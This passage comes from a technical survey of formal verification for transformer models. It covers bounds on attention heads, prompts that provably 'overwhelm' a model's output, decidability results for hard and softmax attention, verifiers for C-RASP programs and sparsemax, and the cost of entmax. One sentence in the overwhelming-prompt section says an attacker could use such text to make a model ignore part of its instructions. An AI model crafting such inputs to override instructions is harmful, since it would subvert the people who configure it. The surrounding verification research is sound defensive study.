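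The hard part is proving this with little computation. If the proof multiplies the four noise matrices together and takes the strength of the strongest pattern in the result, the bound is 10.7. If it instead takes the strength of the strongest pattern in each matrix and multiplies those four numbers, the bound is 43. Measuring each matrix's size by the square root of the sum of its squared entries takes less computation, but the bound is then 2,732, which is useless because it is about six times the whole difference between the scores of 0 and 63. A method designed for differences within a row gives 7.9 if the proof multiplies some of the matrices together and 97 if it multiplies none.

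All these bounds allow for the four matrices lining up in the worst way, which they do not do in the trained model. When Gross and colleagues filled the noise matrices with random numbers of similar size, the largest difference averaged 1.31, not far below the real 1.85. But errors that look random do not necessarily cancel, and the only available proof that these did was the result of the full multiplication, which the researchers were trying to avoid.

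This is a serious problem for deeper models, since four matrices in a single head were already enough to increase 1.85 to 43. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why the errors stay small. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates of typical errors, but such estimates would not certify a model's accuracy.

### Prompts that overwhelm a model

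A different guarantee covers every text up to a given length without explaining the model's algorithm. Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025), in *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, call a model overwhelmed by a fixed text if no additional text up to that length can change the model's next output token. The input consists of the fixed text, then the additional text, then a fixed last token.

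The proof compares two numbers. The worst-case deviation *W* is the most that any logit can differ between two choices of the free text. The other number is the lead of the highest logit over the second highest for one sample input. The model is overwhelmed if

$$W < \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{lead}$$

Suppose the lead is 3 and *W* is 1.4. Changing the free text can lower the leading logit by at most 1.4 and raise any other logit by at most 1.4, so the leading logit stays ahead by at least 0.2.

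To bound *W*, the algorithm finds the lowest possible scores for the fixed tokens and the highest possible scores for the free ones. If *F* is the sum of the exponentials of the fixed tokens' lowest scores, and *R* is the sum of the exponentials of the free tokens' highest scores, then the free text receives at most *R*/(*F* + *R*) of the attention. With 500 fixed tokens whose exponentials are at least 1, and 20 free tokens whose exponentials are at most 3, the free share is at most 60/560, or about 11%. Each additional fixed token lowers this bound because it adds to softmax's shared denominator. The algorithm converts these shares into a bound on the head's output, then adds bounds for layer normalisation and the feed-forward network.

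Stambler and colleagues trained a one-layer model on news articles, using token vectors of 512 entries. The model has a feed-forward network and layer normalisation, so it is closer to a real language model than the maximum-finding models are. But their experiments used a narrower version of the guarantee, in which the free text may be any reordering of one given passage. Reordering leaves the averages and variances in the normalisation step unchanged, which makes the bounds much tighter. They did not demonstrate the guarantee for arbitrary free text on a trained model.

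The free passages were a quotation from *Hamlet* and a sentence from *The Old Man and the Sea*. The fixed texts, of up to 500 tokens, were random tokens, news sentences or the phrase "what is it" repeated many times. The bound on *W* stayed flat for short fixed texts and fell sharply at around 180 and 350 tokens. The algorithm proved that some of these texts overwhelm the model. With the *Hamlet* passage and a repeated or random fixed text, the proof still held as the model generated more tokens. With news sentences or the passage from *The Old Man and the Sea*, it failed after a few tokens.

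Such a proof usually reveals a weakness. For example, a model that ignores the order of its input cannot determine whether a program defines a variable before using it. An attacker might also use an overwhelming text to make a model ignore part of its instructions.

### Beyond one layer

Stambler and colleagues note that their method extends to deeper models, but with bounds too loose to be useful. Two theoretical results from 2026 apply to transformers of any depth. A lemma in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* compares two texts of equal length that follow the same prefix and end in the same token. The model's outputs on them differ by at most a constant times the ratio of text length to prefix length. So a long enough prefix makes any given transformer nearly insensitive to the text that follows, apart from its last token.

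The constant can be enormous. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) bounds the effect of changing one earlier token on position *n* of an *L*-layer model by

$$C\,\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n}$$

The logarithms appear because each layer spreads the change to more positions, all of which feed into the next layer. At *n* = 1,000, the fraction is 0.001 for one layer, 0.048 for three and about 1.7 million for twelve, the depth of GPT-2 small. The bound still approaches zero as *n* grows, but it is useless for a model of that depth at ordinary text lengths.

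A more practical attempt to handle deeper models proves claims only for small neighbourhoods of inputs, not for all inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies statements about a head's mechanism, such as which token it attends to most, when every token vector may change slightly. The method keeps the query-key product as an exact quadratic expression, whereas linear bound propagation would replace it with planes.

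Earlier researchers identified two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small as detecting repeated words. With changes of up to 0.0005 per vector entry, one head provably kept its top target in all 60 test sentences and the other in only one. This contrast is a reason to examine the second head, although a failed certificate does not prove that it is fragile. The changes are tiny, since even 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token.

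For later layers, Zhang and colleagues approximate all the preceding layers by a linear function. To bound the error, they estimate it from samples and multiply the estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. Sampling can miss the worst case, so the results for these layers are strong evidence rather than proofs, although they describe all their certified results as sound. They searched 450 cases for a counterexample and found none. They also derive an error bound that needs no sampling, but in a four-layer test model it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate.

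Ladner and Althoff (2026) try to keep errors from compounding by verifying each layer separately in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. They study sparse networks that researchers use as readable stand-ins for a language model's internal computations, and prove a limit on how far each stand-in can differ from the original within a set of nearby inputs. For one layer of GPT-2, retraining the stand-in with verification in mind reduced the proven limit by about 90%.

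These results can be joined into a proof about the whole model only if every possible output of one block lies within the input set already verified for the next. This condition does not yet hold, because the verified set in the sixth layer of GPT-2 is about five times too small. Ladner and Althoff suggest using more computation for the bounds, enlarging the sets, or retraining blocks of the language model so that their outputs vary less.

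## Hard attention and proofs that cover inputs of every length

The guarantees described so far cover inputs of a fixed or limited length, but some properties concern inputs of every length. For example, a model that checks code should reject any program with an unclosed bracket, however long the program is. Much of the theory about such properties uses hard attention, a simplification of softmax that makes a transformer's behaviour easier to describe exactly.

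### Two kinds of hard attention

Hard attention gives all the weight to the token with the highest score. In the running example, where the values are 4, 2 and 0, the output is therefore 4 instead of 2.64.

The definition also needs a rule for ties. Unique hard attention picks one of the tied tokens, either the leftmost or the rightmost. Average-hard attention divides the weight equally among them. If the first two scores in the example were both 1, the output would be 4 with the leftmost rule, 2 with the rightmost rule and 3 with averaging. The choice matters for verification because averaging, unlike copying one token's value, can create new numbers.

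### Whether a transformer accepts anything at all

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies encoders that accept or reject a text. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether a given encoder accepts at least one input, whatever its length. Many verification tasks have this form. For example, to verify that a model accepts only texts with matching brackets, we look for a text with mismatched brackets that the model accepts. If no algorithm can decide satisfiability, none can decide these more general tasks either.

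The first theorem is that the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. It assumes average-hard attention, exact arithmetic, and position embeddings that give each token its position number and the sum of all position numbers up to that point. A small ReLU network may also adjust each attention score. The second theorem extends the result to arithmetic whose number of bits grows only logarithmically with input length.

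The proof uses tiling puzzles. A puzzle specifies a finite set of tiles, which tiles come first and last, and which tiles may be next to each other or in the same column of consecutive rows. The first row has one tile, the second has two, and so on, for as many rows as necessary. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary such puzzle has a solution.

For each puzzle, the proof constructs a four-layer encoder that reads a list of tiles, row by row. The first two layers work out the row and column of each tile. In the third, three heads attend to the previous tile, the next tile, and the tile in the same column of the next row, and a feed-forward network checks the rules. The last layer collects the results. The encoder accepts at least one input exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so an algorithm for satisfiability would also decide which puzzles are solvable.

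This proof relies on hard attention to pick out exact positions, and it left the question open for softmax. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) answered it by proving that satisfiability is undecidable for softmax transformers with only two layers, no position embeddings and no restriction on which tokens can attend to which. In the construction, all queries and keys are zero, so every score is equal, and both softmax and average-hard attention give each of the *n* tokens a weight of 1/*n*.

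Two layers of averaging can multiply two counts. Suppose a text has three *a*'s, two *b*'s and an end marker, six tokens in all. The first layer computes the share of *a*'s, 3/6 = 0.5. A ReLU step keeps this number at each *b* and sets it to 0 elsewhere. The second layer's average is then 2 × 0.5 / 6 = 1/6, which is the product of the two counts, 3 × 2, divided by 6². A transformer can therefore test whether the letter counts in a text solve a polynomial equation. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, so none can decide whether such a transformer accepts at least one text. Two layers are enough because any polynomial equation can be rewritten as a system of quadratic ones, but the result does not hold for one layer.

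This construction uses neither the exponential nor the query-key product, which Ataei identified as the source of difficulty in a single head. The argument applies to any replacement for softmax whose weights sum to one and are equal for tokens with equal scores. Such a replacement alone cannot make the general problem decidable.

### Limiting the length or the precision

Limiting the input length makes the problem decidable, because an algorithm can then try every input up to the limit. For the average-hard encoders above, the problem is still NP-complete when measured against the length limit.

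The other way is to use fixed-width arithmetic, which represents every number with the same number of bits, as real hardware does. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange prove that satisfiability is then in NEXPTIME, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. The theorem covers both softmax and average-hard attention, provided the position embeddings repeat after a fixed period.

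With a fixed number of bits, a transformer can distinguish only a limited number of situations. If it accepts a very long text, we can therefore remove some section whose length is a multiple of the position embeddings' period without changing the answer. Repeating this gives an accepted text whose length is at most exponential in the size of the model, so the search can stop at that length. If the position embeddings can be arbitrary, the problem remains decidable but is NEXPTIME-hard. The hardness proof again uses hard attention.

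A deployed softmax model uses fixed-width numbers, so an algorithm could in principle answer such questions about it. But the search would be too large to run, because it grows exponentially, with an exponent that depends on a measure of model size that includes the vocabulary. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

### Unique hard attention and temporal logic

Much more is known about unique hard attention. In *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023) determine exactly which languages (sets of strings) these transformers can recognise when they have no position embeddings and each head looks only at earlier tokens or only at later ones, never at the current token.

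The answer is the star-free languages, which we can build from single letters using union, concatenation and complement, without a repetition operator. The empty string, *ab*, *abab*, *ababab* and so on form a star-free language, because they are the strings that do not start with *b*, do not end with *a*, and never contain *aa* or *bb*. The strings made of an even number of *a*'s do not form one, because recognising them requires counting modulo two.

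Linear temporal logic describes the same languages. Its formulas are true or false at each position in a string. The formula "*A* since *B*" is true at a position if *B* is true at some earlier position and *A* is true at every position in between. For example, "*e* since *b*" is true when the most recent earlier letter other than *e* is a *b*.

The "since" operator closely matches what an attention head does. A head that looks at earlier tokens and breaks ties to the right copies from position *j* if no token before *j* has a higher score and every token between *j* and the current position has a lower one. We can write the second condition with "since". *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2026) translates a whole transformer in this way, with one formula for each vector that each layer can produce.

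The translation works because the number of possible vectors is finite. A token's new vector depends only on its old vector and the one it copies. With a two-letter alphabet, there are at most 6 different vectors after one attention layer and 42 after two, however long the input is. These counts include tokens that have nothing to attend to. Softmax and average-hard attention in exact arithmetic can produce a different number for each input length *n*, such as 1/*n*, so no finite list of formulas can cover them all.

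An algorithm can decide whether at least one string satisfies a given formula of temporal logic. It can therefore decide whether a transformer with unique hard attention accepts any input at all, whether two such transformers are equivalent, and whether one satisfies any other property that the logic can express. The answers cover inputs of every length, and the method is sound and complete.

### The cost of a complete answer

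Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin prove that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one input is EXPSPACE-complete, as is deciding whether two of them are equivalent. EXPSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory exponential in the size of the problem. It contains NEXPTIME, and the known algorithms for its hardest problems take doubly exponential time.

The difficulty is that a small transformer can accept only extremely long inputs. For example, an input might consist of blocks, each containing a 4-bit number and a letter. A head can attend from each block to the previous one and check that the number has increased by one. If the first number must be 0000 and the last 1111, the transformer accepts only inputs with 16 blocks. With *N*-bit numbers, the input must have 2*ᴺ* blocks.

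The proof then treats these blocks as one row of a grid and adds more rows. Another head attends from each block to the most recent block with the same number, which is in the same column of the previous row. The transformer can now check a computation that uses 2*ᴺ* memory cells, with one row for each step. A counter with that much memory can run for 2 to the power of 2*ᴺ* steps. For *N* = 10, the shortest accepted input would have more than 10³⁰⁸ tokens.

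The tie-breaking rule affects the complexity too. If every head attends to earlier tokens and breaks ties by choosing the leftmost, the problem is in NEXPTIME. The translation then needs only the operator "at some earlier position", which is weaker than "since".

| Attention | Arithmetic | Position information | Does it accept any input? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-hard | Exact or logarithmic precision | Position numbers and their sums | Undecidable | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
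| Softmax or average-hard, two layers | Exact | None | Undecidable | Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues |
| Softmax or average-hard | Fixed width | Periodic | Decidable, in NEXPTIME | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
| Average-hard | Fixed width | Arbitrary | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
| Unique hard | Exact or fixed precision | Order only | Decidable, EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |

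These are worst-case results, and a trained model may not contain such counters. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for restricted designs that can't encode them, since verifying those designs might take less computation. They don't report a working verifier, and they say formal verification of transformers is still largely infeasible.

### How far the results carry over to softmax

At fixed precision, softmax attention is weaker than unique hard attention. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that softmax transformers whose tokens attend only to earlier tokens are as expressive as a small fragment of first-order logic. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) restates this result using a temporal logic whose only temporal operator is "at some earlier position". The equivalence depends on how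 numbers are rounded, because the order in which a computer adds them can change the sum inside softmax.

Conversely, a softmax head can approximate hard attention by first dividing its scores by a small number, the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, the scores in the running example become 10, 5 and 0. The first weight rises to 0.993, and the output is 3.99, close to 4. But a temperature that works for a short text can fail for a long one. If 1,000 tokens had the second-best score of 0.5, the best match would receive only 13% of the weight at the same temperature.

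*Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Strobl and colleagues, 2026) proves that a softmax transformer can approximately simulate any average-hard transformer with the same parameters if its temperature falls as the input gets longer. The temperature must be somewhat lower than the gap between the highest score and the next one. Softmax transformers can also recognise every language that unique-hard transformers can, using either a falling temperature or position embeddings that grow with the input length. A small bonus for position breaks ties. After each attention step, a feed-forward network rounds values near 0 or 1 to exactly 0 or 1, so errors do not build up across layers.

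Ordinary softmax attention has a fixed temperature, so without layer normalisation or unbounded position embeddings, the influence of a single token fades in long inputs, as the previous section described. In hard attention, a single token can still switch the attention completely. Where the simulation applies, it only converts hard attention into softmax. It therefore suggests that verifying these softmax models is no easier than verifying hard-attention models, but it does not let us apply the decision procedure for unique hard attention to a trained softmax model.

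### Verifying programs that count

C-RASP, a small programming language, is closer to what softmax transformers learn. A program is a list of rules that a computer evaluates at each position. Some rules are true or false, and others are counts, such as the number of *a*'s so far. Programs can add, subtract and compare counts but cannot multiply them. Four rules are enough to recognise balanced brackets:

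1. Count the opening brackets so far.
2. Count the closing brackets so far.
3. Mark a violation wherever the second count is larger than the first.
4. Accept if there are no violations and the two counts are equal.

The string "[]][" has two opening and two closing brackets, but the program rejects it because closing brackets outnumber opening ones at the third character. A transformer can do this kind of counting with equal attention weights, which give it each token's share of the text.

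*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves, for an idealised form of training, that transformers trained on short inputs also succeed on longer ones if the task has a C-RASP program. It conjectures that these are the only tasks for which this happens. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) describes C-RASP as the best known predictor of such generalisation.

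Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues found evidence against the stronger conjecture. They trained softmax encoders to decide whether the number of *b*'s in a string is at most the *k*th power of the number of *a*'s. No C-RASP program can do this for *k* of 2 or more. After training on strings of up to 500 letters, the encoders were at least 94% accurate on strings of 501 to 1,000 letters for every *k* from 1 to 5.

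Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, built the first automatic verifier for C-RASP. It translates each program into Lustre, a language for embedded software, where each count becomes a running total updated at every token. Kind2, a model checker that uses SMT solvers, then tries to prove a property for inputs of every length or find a counterexample. The verifier can check whether a program accepts every string, whether it accepts only strings that another program accepts, and whether two programs are equivalent.

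The researchers tested the verifier on 18 small languages, including balanced brackets and strings with at least as many *a*'s as *b*'s. The programs they list have between 2 and 20 rules. In one test, a random search looked for a simpler program equivalent to a given one. Kind2 checked each candidate, and any counterexample was added to the examples that guided the search. For 15 of the 18 languages, this produced a provably equivalent program within the 300-second limit. Verification took between 10 and 91 seconds per language, or roughly two to four seconds per search round.

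In a second test, the program had to fit a set of labelled examples and accept only strings allowed by a partial specification. This succeeded for 11 of the 18 languages, and verification took 6 to 48 seconds.

The verifier is sound but cannot be complete, because deciding whether a C-RASP program accepts anything is also undecidable. This also limits testing, since two different programs can agree on every string up to some length and disagree only beyond it. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) shows that the length at which the first disagreement may appear grows faster than any computable function of program size, so we cannot calculate in advance how much testing would prove two programs equivalent. For a fragment of C-RASP that matches fixed-precision transformers, the length is at most exponential, so exhaustive testing would work in principle.

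### From programs to trained models

None of these proofs applies directly to a trained language model. Hard attention is difficult to train because small changes in the scores usually don't change the output. In the running example, raising the second score from 0.5 to 0.9 leaves the output at 4, and the output jumps to 2 once that score passes 1. The derivative with respect to the scores is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist, so the gradient gives no information about how to adjust the queries and keys.

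C-RASP can describe softmax models, but Jiang and colleagues generate their programs from examples of the task and do not extract them from transformers. A program and a transformer trained on the same task can behave very differently. For example, one task is to recognise even-length strings of *a*'s. The search took under two seconds to find a program that classified all the examples correctly. A transformer trained on this task for about 18 minutes was only 53% accurate on strings of 101 to 150 letters, so a proof about the program does not describe that transformer.

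*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) presents a method that rewrites a trained transformer as a program in a related language, then intervenes on its parts to find a small portion that is sufficient. Bakalova (2026) reports that the method recovers readable programs from small transformers that learned algorithmic and formal-language tasks and generalised to longer inputs. The method has not produced a program for a whole language model, although other researchers have replaced individual heads with programs in a model the size of GPT-2. To transfer a proof from an extracted program to the original transformer, we would also have to prove that the two agree on every input the proof covers.

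## Sparsemax attention and exact solvers

Hard attention provides no useful gradient for training. Softmax does, but solvers for linear and quadratic constraints cannot represent its exponential exactly. Sparsemax has a useful gradient and no exponential. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) proposed it as a replacement for softmax that can give some tokens a weight of exactly zero.

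### How sparsemax computes the weights

A list of attention weights is a point on the probability simplex, the set of lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. For three tokens, this set is a triangle. Sparsemax treats the scores as a point too, and returns the point on the simplex nearest to it in Euclidean distance. The returned point often lies on an edge or corner of the simplex, where at least one weight is zero.

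In practice, sparsemax subtracts a threshold τ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

$$a_j = \max(0,\; s_j - \tau)$$

To find the threshold, sort the scores from highest to lowest and compute a test number for each position *k* in the sorted list:

$$\rho_k = 1 + k\,s_{(k)} - (s_{(1)} + \dots + s_{(k)})$$

The number of tokens that receive any weight is the largest *k* for which this is positive. The threshold τ is the sum of those tokens' scores minus one, all divided by *k*.

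The running example has scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, so the test numbers are 1, 0.5 and −0.5. The first two are positive, so two tokens receive weight, and the threshold is (1.5 − 1)/2 = 0.25. The weights are (0.75, 0.25, 0), whereas softmax gives (0.51, 0.31, 0.19). The head's output is 3.5, between softmax's 2.64 and hard attention's 4.

Raising the second score from 0.5 to 0.9 steadily lowers the output from 3.5 to 3.1, so training has a gradient it can use to adjust the queries and keys. The same change had no effect with hard attention. The gradient vanishes only when one token has all the weight, which happens when its score exceeds every other score by at least 1.

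Sparsemax can also be more sensitive than softmax to differences between scores. Martins and Astudillo prove that two softmax weights never differ by more than half the difference between their scores. For sparsemax the limit is the whole difference, and the first two weights in the example reach it.

### What a solver can and cannot simplify

Sparsemax is a linear function of the scores as long as the set of tokens that receive weight stays the same. In the example, the first weight is (1 + *s*₁ − *s*₂)/2 and the second is (1 + *s*₂ − *s*₁)/2. The formula changes when a token's weight becomes zero or stops being zero. There is one formula for each non-empty set of tokens, so three tokens allow seven formulas and ten allow 1,023. A solver can write each formula as linear constraints and use yes-or-no variables to track which one applies. The exponential function is curved everywhere, so no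 finite number of linear pieces can reproduce it.

Suppose again that each score can move by up to 0.1. The third token would receive weight only if 1 + 2*s*₃ were larger than *s*₁ + *s*₂, but the left side is at most 1.2 and the right side at least 1.3. Its weight stays at zero, so the output is exactly 3 + *s*₁ − *s*₂, which ranges from 3.3 to 3.7. The solver can find this range without a relaxation. The output can rise by 0.2, though, compared with 0.14 for softmax under the same changes.

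This calculation starts from the scores. If the token vectors also vary, the query-key and weight-value products remain, so the output is a cubic polynomial in the input within each piece of sparsemax. A solver can keep every constraint quadratic by introducing extra variables for the scores and weights, but it cannot make them all linear.

With two tokens, sparsemax's output increases with the score until one token has all the weight, so Ataei's hardness result should carry over. Sparsemax's theoretical advantage is that a complete algorithm is known to exist, because Tarski's result covers polynomial constraints with case splits.

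### An exact verifier for lane-departure warnings

In *Are Transformers More Robust?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) built a verifier for small sparsemax transformers. They wrote the model as a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program, an optimisation problem that allows whole-number and continuous variables, and products of two variables in its constraints. The Gurobi solver searches for the smallest change to an input that makes the model choose a wrong class. If it proves that no such change exists within a given radius of the input, the model is robust there. Otherwise, given enough time, it finds the exact distance to the nearest failure.

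The sorting step uses a square table of variables that can only be 0 or 1, with exactly one 1 in each row and column. Multiplying the scores by this table rearranges them, and further constraints require the result to be in descending order. For each test number ρₖ, another variable ζₖ records whether it is positive:

$$\rho_k \le M^{+}\zeta_k, \qquad -\rho_k + \eta \le M^{-}(1-\zeta_k)$$

*M*⁺ and *M*⁻ are constants large enough not to rule out any possible value of ρ, and η is a tiny number such as 0.000001. In the running example, ρ₂ is 0.5, so ζ₂ = 0 would violate the first inequality. Since ρ₃ is −0.5, ζ₃ = 1 would violate the second. The sum of the ζ's is the number of tokens that receive weight. The division in the formula for τ becomes one more quadratic constraint, requiring τ times this number to equal the sum of the chosen scores minus one.

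The encoding is exact except that it excludes inputs for which a test number falls in the very small gap strictly between 0 and η. Liao and colleagues also removed the division by the standard deviation from layer normalisation.

Their model warns a driver when a car is about to leave its lane. It reads ten time steps covering one second of motorway driving, with 14 measurements per step, such as speed, distance from the lane centre and time to collision with nearby vehicles. It predicts whether the car will leave its lane to the left, to the right or not at all, and how soon. The verified version has one layer with two heads of width 4. The largest networks in the study have only about 1,600 neurons.

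Even with changes allowed only in the last time step, the program had about 4,000 linear constraints, 700 quadratic ones and 2,500 yes-or-no variables. Two techniques made it faster to solve. The first is to compute an interval for each attention weight in advance, using the fact that a weight is lowest when its own score is at its minimum and all the others are at their maximum. These intervals were usually about a tenth as wide as the range from 0 to 1. The second is to search outwards in steps, first for changes up to 0.01, then for changes between 0.01 and 0.02, and so on. If the solver runs out of time, the completed steps still prove that no change within the range they covered succeeds.

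| Technique | Mean time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain encoding | 2,367 s | 3,603 s |
| Intervals for sparsemax weights | 950 s | 2,937 s |
| Outward search in steps of 0.01 | 794 s | 1,557 s |
| Both | 223 s | 644 s |

These times are for five random inputs, and the plain encoding reached its time limit of about an hour on some of them. At best, an exact answer for one input to this tiny model took almost four minutes on average. Vertex-CROWN takes about a second per image on a larger softmax block, but when it fails to verify an image, the cause could be either a fragile model or a loose bound.

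An exact solver removes that ambiguity and allows a fair comparison between architectures. Liao and colleagues compared their transformer with a network of similar size in which a small feed-forward network replaced attention. The transformer classified 98.3% of cases correctly and the feed-forward network 97.5%. On 60 inputs that both classified correctly, the transformer tolerated the larger change in 26 cases and the feed-forward network in 32, with two ties. That difference is too small to favour either architecture.

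The next comparison, which used five networks of each kind and 20 inputs per network, gave a clearer result. No change of total size up to 0.01 altered any of the feed-forward networks' 100 answers, but such changes could alter 31 of the transformers' 100. For those 31, the smallest change that altered the answer averaged 0.0041. Earlier experiments on images had suggested that transformers were more robust, but those experiments relied on testing, which can miss the worst change. Liao and colleagues studied one task and did not verify a softmax version, so the greater steepness of sparsemax may have contributed to the difference.

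### Four properties of an 8,000-parameter model

Somani used sparsemax to prove statements about how a small language model works. The model has about 8,000 parameters and a 32-token vocabulary. Its feed-forward layers use LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. It replaces layer normalisation with Signed L1 BandNorm, which keeps the sum of the positive entries and the sum of the negative entries within set limits. An SMT solver can represent both LeakyReLU and Signed L1 BandNorm with linear pieces.

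Somani trained the model on two tasks: choosing a single or double closing quotation mark, and choosing a square or curly closing bracket. Each task has 128 possible inputs, and the model learned to answer all of them correctly. Somani then extracted a circuit for each task, which is a part of the model that is enough to do the task. A circuit consists of edges, each of which carries the output of one component, such as an attention layer, to another. Deleting an edge sets its contribution to zero. The quotation-mark circuit has three edges, and the bracket circuit has six.

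The solver checked four properties of each circuit:

1. Functional equivalence: on every input, the circuit chooses the same token as a short reference program.
2. Edge necessity: for every edge, there is at least one input on which deleting that edge changes the answer.
3. Invariance: changing tokens that are irrelevant to the task never changes the answer.
4. Final-residual robustness: the answer stays the same if every entry of the circuit's last internal vector changes by up to a fixed amount.

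To prove edge necessity, the solver must find an input for each edge, whereas for the other properties it must rule out counterexamples. Even if every edge is necessary, a different circuit might do the task with fewer edges.

All four properties held for both circuits. Each task has just 128 inputs, so only robustness, which involves continuous changes, needs the solver. These changes enter after the last attention layer and pass only through the final normalisation and the output matrix, so the queries, keys and attention weights are fixed numbers for any given input. The proofs therefore avoid the products of continuously varying quantities that Liao and colleagues' solver had to handle.

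The normalisation step, BandNorm, also caused problems, because the robustness proof must first show that no allowed change moves it from one linear piece to another. In a retrained model, half of the inputs for each task lay close to a boundary between pieces, and the verifier returned "unknown", although a search found no change that altered an answer. A version without normalisation passed verification.

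Direct verification is not yet feasible for a model the size of GPT-2 small. The obstacles Somani lists include the two kinds of product, the number of possible sparsemax cases, and the width and length of the computation. Somani verified a circuit at that scale only after replacing its attention with a symbolic program.

### What sparsemax costs in capability

In the lane-departure task, sparsemax and softmax were about equally accurate. With one layer and simplified normalisation, sparsemax reached 98.3% accuracy and softmax 98.0%. With two layers, the figures were 98.5% and 98.6%. Language modelling is a harder test, and Somani trained models at the scale of GPT-2 small to measure the drop in performance. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Lower values are better for both.

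| Model | Loss on OpenWebText | Perplexity on WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 3.134 | 52.98 |
| Sparsemax only | 3.197 | 55.72 |
| BandNorm only | 3.318 | 61.89 |
| BandNorm, sparsemax and LeakyReLU | 3.330 | 62.11 |

Sparsemax alone raised the loss on OpenWebText by 0.063, which corresponds to about 6.5% higher perplexity. Adding both sparsemax and LeakyReLU to the model with BandNorm raised the loss by only 0.012, so LeakyReLU adds almost nothing to the loss. Most of the drop in capability came from replacing layer normalisation.

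Most other recent measurements concern entmax, a family of functions that includes softmax and sparsemax. A parameter α sets how sparse the weights are:

$$a_j = \max\bigl(0,\; (\alpha-1)s_j - \tau\bigr)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

Sparsemax is α-entmax with α = 2, and α-entmax approaches softmax as α approaches 1. Language models that use α-entmax usually set α = 1.5, which gives weights of (0.62, 0.29, 0.08) in the running example. This setting can also produce exact zeros, but its weights are squares of shifted scores, so a solver would need quadratic constraints even for the step from scores to weights.

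At this setting, the small increase in loss that Somani measured disappears. *AdaSplash* (2025) reports a loss of 3.263 for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, compared with 3.283 with softmax. The two studies used different training data, so their losses are not directly comparable, but each compares against its own softmax baseline. *AdaSplash* also tests true sparsemax in two pretrained encoders, raising α gradually from 1 to 2 during further training. On four document-retrieval tasks, the sparsemax encoders scored higher than the softmax ones in seven of eight comparisons. In ModernBERT, the stronger of the two encoders, α = 1.5 scored higher than sparsemax on all four tasks.

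In *AdaSplash-2*, Gonçalves, Pitorro and colleagues (2026) trained entmax models with up to a billion parameters and found that how they compare with softmax models depends on how the model represents position. With rotary encoding, a common method that rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, the billion-parameter entmax model averaged 51.2% on short-text benchmarks and the softmax model 52.5%. With a scheme in which half the heads ignore position and the other half favour nearby tokens, entmax averaged 53.1% and softmax 53.0%. On RULER, a set of long-text tests, entmax scored 39.4% and softmax 36.8% at 32,000 tokens with this scheme, but with rotary encoding entmax scored 23.4% and softmax 27.3%.

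Exact zeros can help with long texts because irrelevant tokens no longer take a share of the attention. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, trained models with 420 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens. On scientific papers of that length, perplexity was 16.85 with entmax and 17.10 with softmax. The gap was wider at eight times the length, where perplexity was 10.07 with entmax and 12.71 with softmax.

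But a fixed α can also discard too many tokens. The spread of the scores tends to grow with the number of tokens, which pushes more scores below the threshold. Vasylenko and colleagues trained small models to look up stored items in sequences of 64 tokens, then tested them on sequences 256 times as long. Softmax was 80.2% accurate and entmax 66.8%. When each head could learn to rescale its scores based on sequence length, entmax reached 99.0%.

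Finding the threshold takes extra computation, which used to make entmax much slower to train than softmax. Gonçalves and colleagues' implementation is at least as fast as FlashAttention-2, a standard fast implementation of softmax attention, when more than about 60% of the blocks of attention weights are zero. The zeros also save computation when the model generates text. Duarte, Couceiro and Treviso (2026) prove in *EntmaxKV* that skipping tokens with zero weight leaves the output unchanged. In the running example, removing the third token leaves sparsemax's output at 3.5 but raises softmax's from 2.64 to 3.24.

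## Replacing attention heads with programs in a GPT-2-scale model

Somani could not directly verify circuits from a model of GPT-2 small's size, mainly because sparsemax leaves the query-key and weight-value products in place. Over a 20-token prompt, one head compares 210 pairs of tokens, and each score is a sum of 64 products, so there are 13,440 query-key products. Multiplying the weights by the values adds another 13,440. In the July 2026 revision of the paper, Somani therefore changes the model, first removing layer normalisation and then replacing selected heads with small programs.

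### Removing layer normalisation

Somani's earlier substitute for layer normalisation, BandNorm, had raised the loss by 0.184, about three times as much as sparsemax did. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues had already found a solution for trained GPT-2 models that raised the loss less, described in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025).

Baroni and colleagues replace the standard deviation in layer normalisation with a fixed number, its average over many tokens. Layer normalisation then only subtracts the mean, multiplies by constants and adds constants, which makes it linear. The next matrix can therefore absorb it, and the verifier has nothing extra to encode.

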